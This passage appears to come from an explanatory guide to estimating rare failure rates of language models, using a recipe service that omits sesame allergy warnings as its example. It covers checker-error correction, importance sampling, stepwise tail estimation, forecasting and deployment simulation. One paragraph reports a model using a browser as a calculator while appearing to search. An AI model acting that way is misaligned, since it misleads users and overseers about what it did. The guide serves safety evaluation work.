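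The tester also has to find the sesame recipes without relying on the service's ingredient table. If the table doesn't list halva as containing sesame, a sample chosen with the table will leave out the recipes most likely to lack a warning. Suppose the table misses 100 sesame recipes a month, scattered among 95,000 others. A person would have to check about 2,850 randomly chosen recipes for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching for dishes that traditionally contain sesame would be much quicker.

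### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Checking thousands of recipes by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model as the checker. The checker's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound texts it passes. Model A leaves out 100 sesame warnings in 100,000 recipes. A checker with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 95 of the 100 recipes with a missing warning, along with about 999 of the 99,900 sound recipes.

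| | Warning missing | No missing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 |

The checker reports 1,094 errors, almost 11 times the real number, because 1% of a very large group is more than 95% of a very small one. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 / 0.94, or 0.1%.

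The result is exact only because the example assumes a known specificity. If the service's figure for specificity were a tenth of a percentage point too high, at 99.1%, the formula would give 0.21%, about double the correct estimate. If it were a tenth of a point too low, at 98.9%, the formula would give a number slightly below zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. With r for the reported rate, θ for the corrected rate, s for specificity and t for sensitivity, the variance of the corrected rate is

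[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (s + t − 1)².

The checker reads n texts, and people label m₀ sound texts and m₁ faulty ones to measure how often it is wrong. With 1,000 labelled sound texts and 100 faulty ones, the standard error of Model A's estimated error rate is 0.34 percentage points, more than three times the rate itself. Almost all of that comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the checker's specificity. To reduce this term to the size of the first, people would have to label about 91,000 sound texts, which means doing nearly all the checking themselves.

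Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, apply the same reasoning to release decisions. In their test, a developer may release a model only if the reported rate falls below a limit, and the limit gets stricter when people have labelled fewer texts. They also derive when adding a checker to a small set of human labels beats using the labels alone. With f for the checker's false alarm rate, α for the highest acceptable error rate and R for the model's true rate, the condition is

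(t − f)² > [ α² t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

For a limit of 0.1%, a true rate of 0.05% and the checker above, the left side is 0.88 and the right side is about 20, so the checker makes the test worse. It would help only if its false alarm rate were below about 0.04%. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose precision when failures are rare, so the 0.04% figure is rough.

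Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker for transaction agents that found about a fifth of the defects and reported none in one part of the study. No correction can turn a report of zero into the true rate. The formula can also produce a zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier had an estimated specificity of 96.8%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero means only that the classifier couldn't distinguish the errors from its own false alarms.

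The service also has to measure the checker's mistakes again for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a checker that graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model but only 1.09 for the other, where 1 would mean the checker was no better than chance. In the case study, correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured for one of them could lead to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

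People therefore need to review the results whenever the checker's false alarm rate is close to or above the error rate being measured. For Model A, they could read all 1,094 flagged recipes and find the 95 real errors, which would remove the false alarms from the count. They also need to sample the recipes that the checker passed. A random sample of 3,000 from all of those would probably include none of the five remaining errors, but the same number drawn from the roughly 4,860 that contain sesame would include about three.

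### Importance sampling

Sampling by hazard changes which requests the model receives. Importance sampling can also change which model answers them. The tester collects texts from a version of the model that fails more often, then weights each text to undo the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the estimate

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

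Here k is the number of texts, and h is 1 if a text contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. The real model would write the text with probability p and the altered model with probability q. By the same principle, if sesame recipes make up 5% of real recipes and 100% of the test, each has a weight of 1/20.

Suppose the real model omits the sesame warning from a particular halva recipe once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered one omits it once in five. In 500 attempts, the real model would have a 95% chance of producing no omissions, while the altered model would produce about 100. Their weights average 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the real model is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

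Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and hallucination, their method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest errors, because they checked the method against 10,000 direct samples per request, in which an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only once on average.

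The altered model must be able to make every error the real one makes. If it omits sesame from noodle recipes but never from desserts, the estimate will leave out the errors in desserts. And if it rarely writes a text that the real model writes often, that text gets a huge weight and can dominate the result. The tester also needs the probability of each text under both models, which in practice requires access to the model's parameters, so a service that rents a commercial model usually can't use the method.

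The estimate applies to one request at a time, and small changes to the request can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one phrasing of "a noodle salad with tahini" may therefore be a poor guide to the others.

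### Approaching a rare failure in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, RARETRAP, which needs only the model's prompts and responses. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one response in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in a hundred passes both. Measuring two probabilities of 10% takes far fewer samples than measuring one of 1%.

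They used it to measure runaway output, such as responses of 20,000 tokens or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens long. The program then made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brought the response below that length, until it had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of those responses passed 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set passed 8,118. In the final set, about a third reached 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000.

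This took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one response of that length. In four configurations where failures were more common, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

The probabilities don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were sequences of 40 tokens that a program chose at random with the help of a second model. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Runaway output is also a different kind of error, since it wastes money rather than giving readers false information.

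A recipe service would need to make several changes to use the method for missing warnings:

- **Requests.** The starting set would have to come from real recipe requests. The changes to them, such as replacing one ingredient, would have to preserve how common each kind of request is.
- **A graded score.** Length rises gradually, while a warning is either present or missing. The service could use the probability that the model gives to "no" in the sesame slot, and raise the threshold in steps from 1% to 50%.
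- **The right answer.** Replacing tahini with yoghurt removes the sesame, so a reliable ingredient check has to follow every change.
- **Ties.** Many recipes might have the same score, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimate.

The steps also have to lead to the failure. If the model assigns very high probability to the claim that halva contains no sesame, there may be no series of near misses that leads from noodles to halva.

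### Forecasting from a smaller test

A developer can try to predict how bad the worst requests will be without searching for them. Each request has its own probability p of producing a failure, even if the failure doesn't appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of requests.

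Researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability that would appear among 90,000. For requests that sought help with misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Across all tests of the worst request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

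The method suits a fixed allergen slot because the service can read the probability of "no" directly, without generating thousands of recipes. It could test 500 sesame recipes and forecast the worst case among the 5,000 it publishes each month. This extrapolation is safer than ERRORQUAKE's mostly unsuccessful attempt to predict severe errors from errors on easier questions, because it involves only one kind of failure.

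The forecast is still an extrapolation. The line is based on only ten scores, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they measured, and always drew both sets from the same source. If the 500 recipes include no halva, the line can't account for it. A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is also too imprecise for a release decision, because it can't distinguish five missing warnings a month from 50. Forecasts are more useful for deciding where to test next.

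### Replaying real requests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for estimating error rates from real requests. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A program then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind is. After release, the same graders measure these rates in real conversations with the new model, so the developers can check the predictions.

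The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts. A detector classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

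The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was usually more accurate when a rate had changed substantially.

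A simulation of a million conversations is also unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling, as in the sesame example.

A recipe service can use the same approach by running last month's requests through the new model. It should give the model the same ingredient table, prompt and blocking rules as the live service, since a mismatch in any of these could distort the result more than a change in the requests would. The service can't test a menu it hasn't launched yet this way, because it has no past requests for that menu.

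### A release rule for the recipe service

The earlier cap of ten missing warnings a month is 0.2% of the service's sesame recipes. A sensible release rule leaves room below that cap by requiring a 95% upper bound of at most 0.1%, or five a month. The service might set this rule in advance.

| Invented release test | Recipes | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Random sesame recipes from recent requests | 7,800 | At most 3 missing warnings |
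| Five risky groups, such as dressings, buns and sweets | 500 each | At most 1 missing warning per group |
| Random sesame-free recipes | 3,000 | At most 30 false warnings |

The first condition provides the bound. The second keeps each risky group's miss rate below 1%, so that a model can't pass on a good average while failing on halva. The third stops a model from passing by warning on everything. Models A and B would both fail the first condition badly, with about 156 and 780 missing warnings respectively.

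A program can read the fixed sesame slot without error, so people only have to confirm which recipes contain sesame. This would take about 440 hours at two minutes per recipe. The labels remain valid for the next model if each request specifies the ingredients and nobody uses the test recipes for training.

After release, people could check 1,000 published sesame recipes a month, chosen at random. Three missing warnings in a month would mean returning to the previous model or holding sesame recipes for review.

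| True miss rate | Chance of withdrawal in a given month |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 0.2% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 88% |
| 2% | Almost 100% |

A monthly count is slow to detect an error rate near the cap, so the service should also total the misses across months. A trigger set at eight misses in six months would catch a true rate of 0.2% about 91% of the time and would go off only about 1% of the time for a model with a true rate of 0.05%.

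The service should respond to some errors before it has measured how often they happen. If a reader has an allergic reaction to a recipe that lacked its warning, the service should withdraw the model at once and search its published recipes for the same ingredient. Even if no one is hurt, it should correct every missing warning that anyone finds and run the same search. But it shouldn't estimate its miss rate from complaints. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

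The test result applies only to the system and the requests that the service tested. A new model, a supplier's update to the old one, a rewritten prompt or a different warning threshold can each change the miss rate and the checker's mistakes, so the service needs to repeat the whole test after any of these changes.

A change in the mix of recipes can change the expected number of missing warnings even if the model stays the same. In the invented hazard sample, halva and similar foods appear in 100 of the 5,000 sesame recipes. If a series on Middle Eastern sweets raised that to 1,000, replacing recipes that name sesame or tahini, the expected number of missing warnings would rise from about five a month to 32. The service can calculate this from its existing results, but it needs new tests for any food that wasn't in the sample.

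A change in users can change both the requests and the harm. If the service lets readers type their own requests, the wording will differ from the test templates, and the miss rate could be very different. If an allergy charity links to the site, more people will be injured at the same miss rate, so the service will need a stricter bound. Rates can also drift without any obvious cause. In the OpenAI study, the typical variation during one model's release was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, so the monthly checks have to continue even when nothing seems to have changed.
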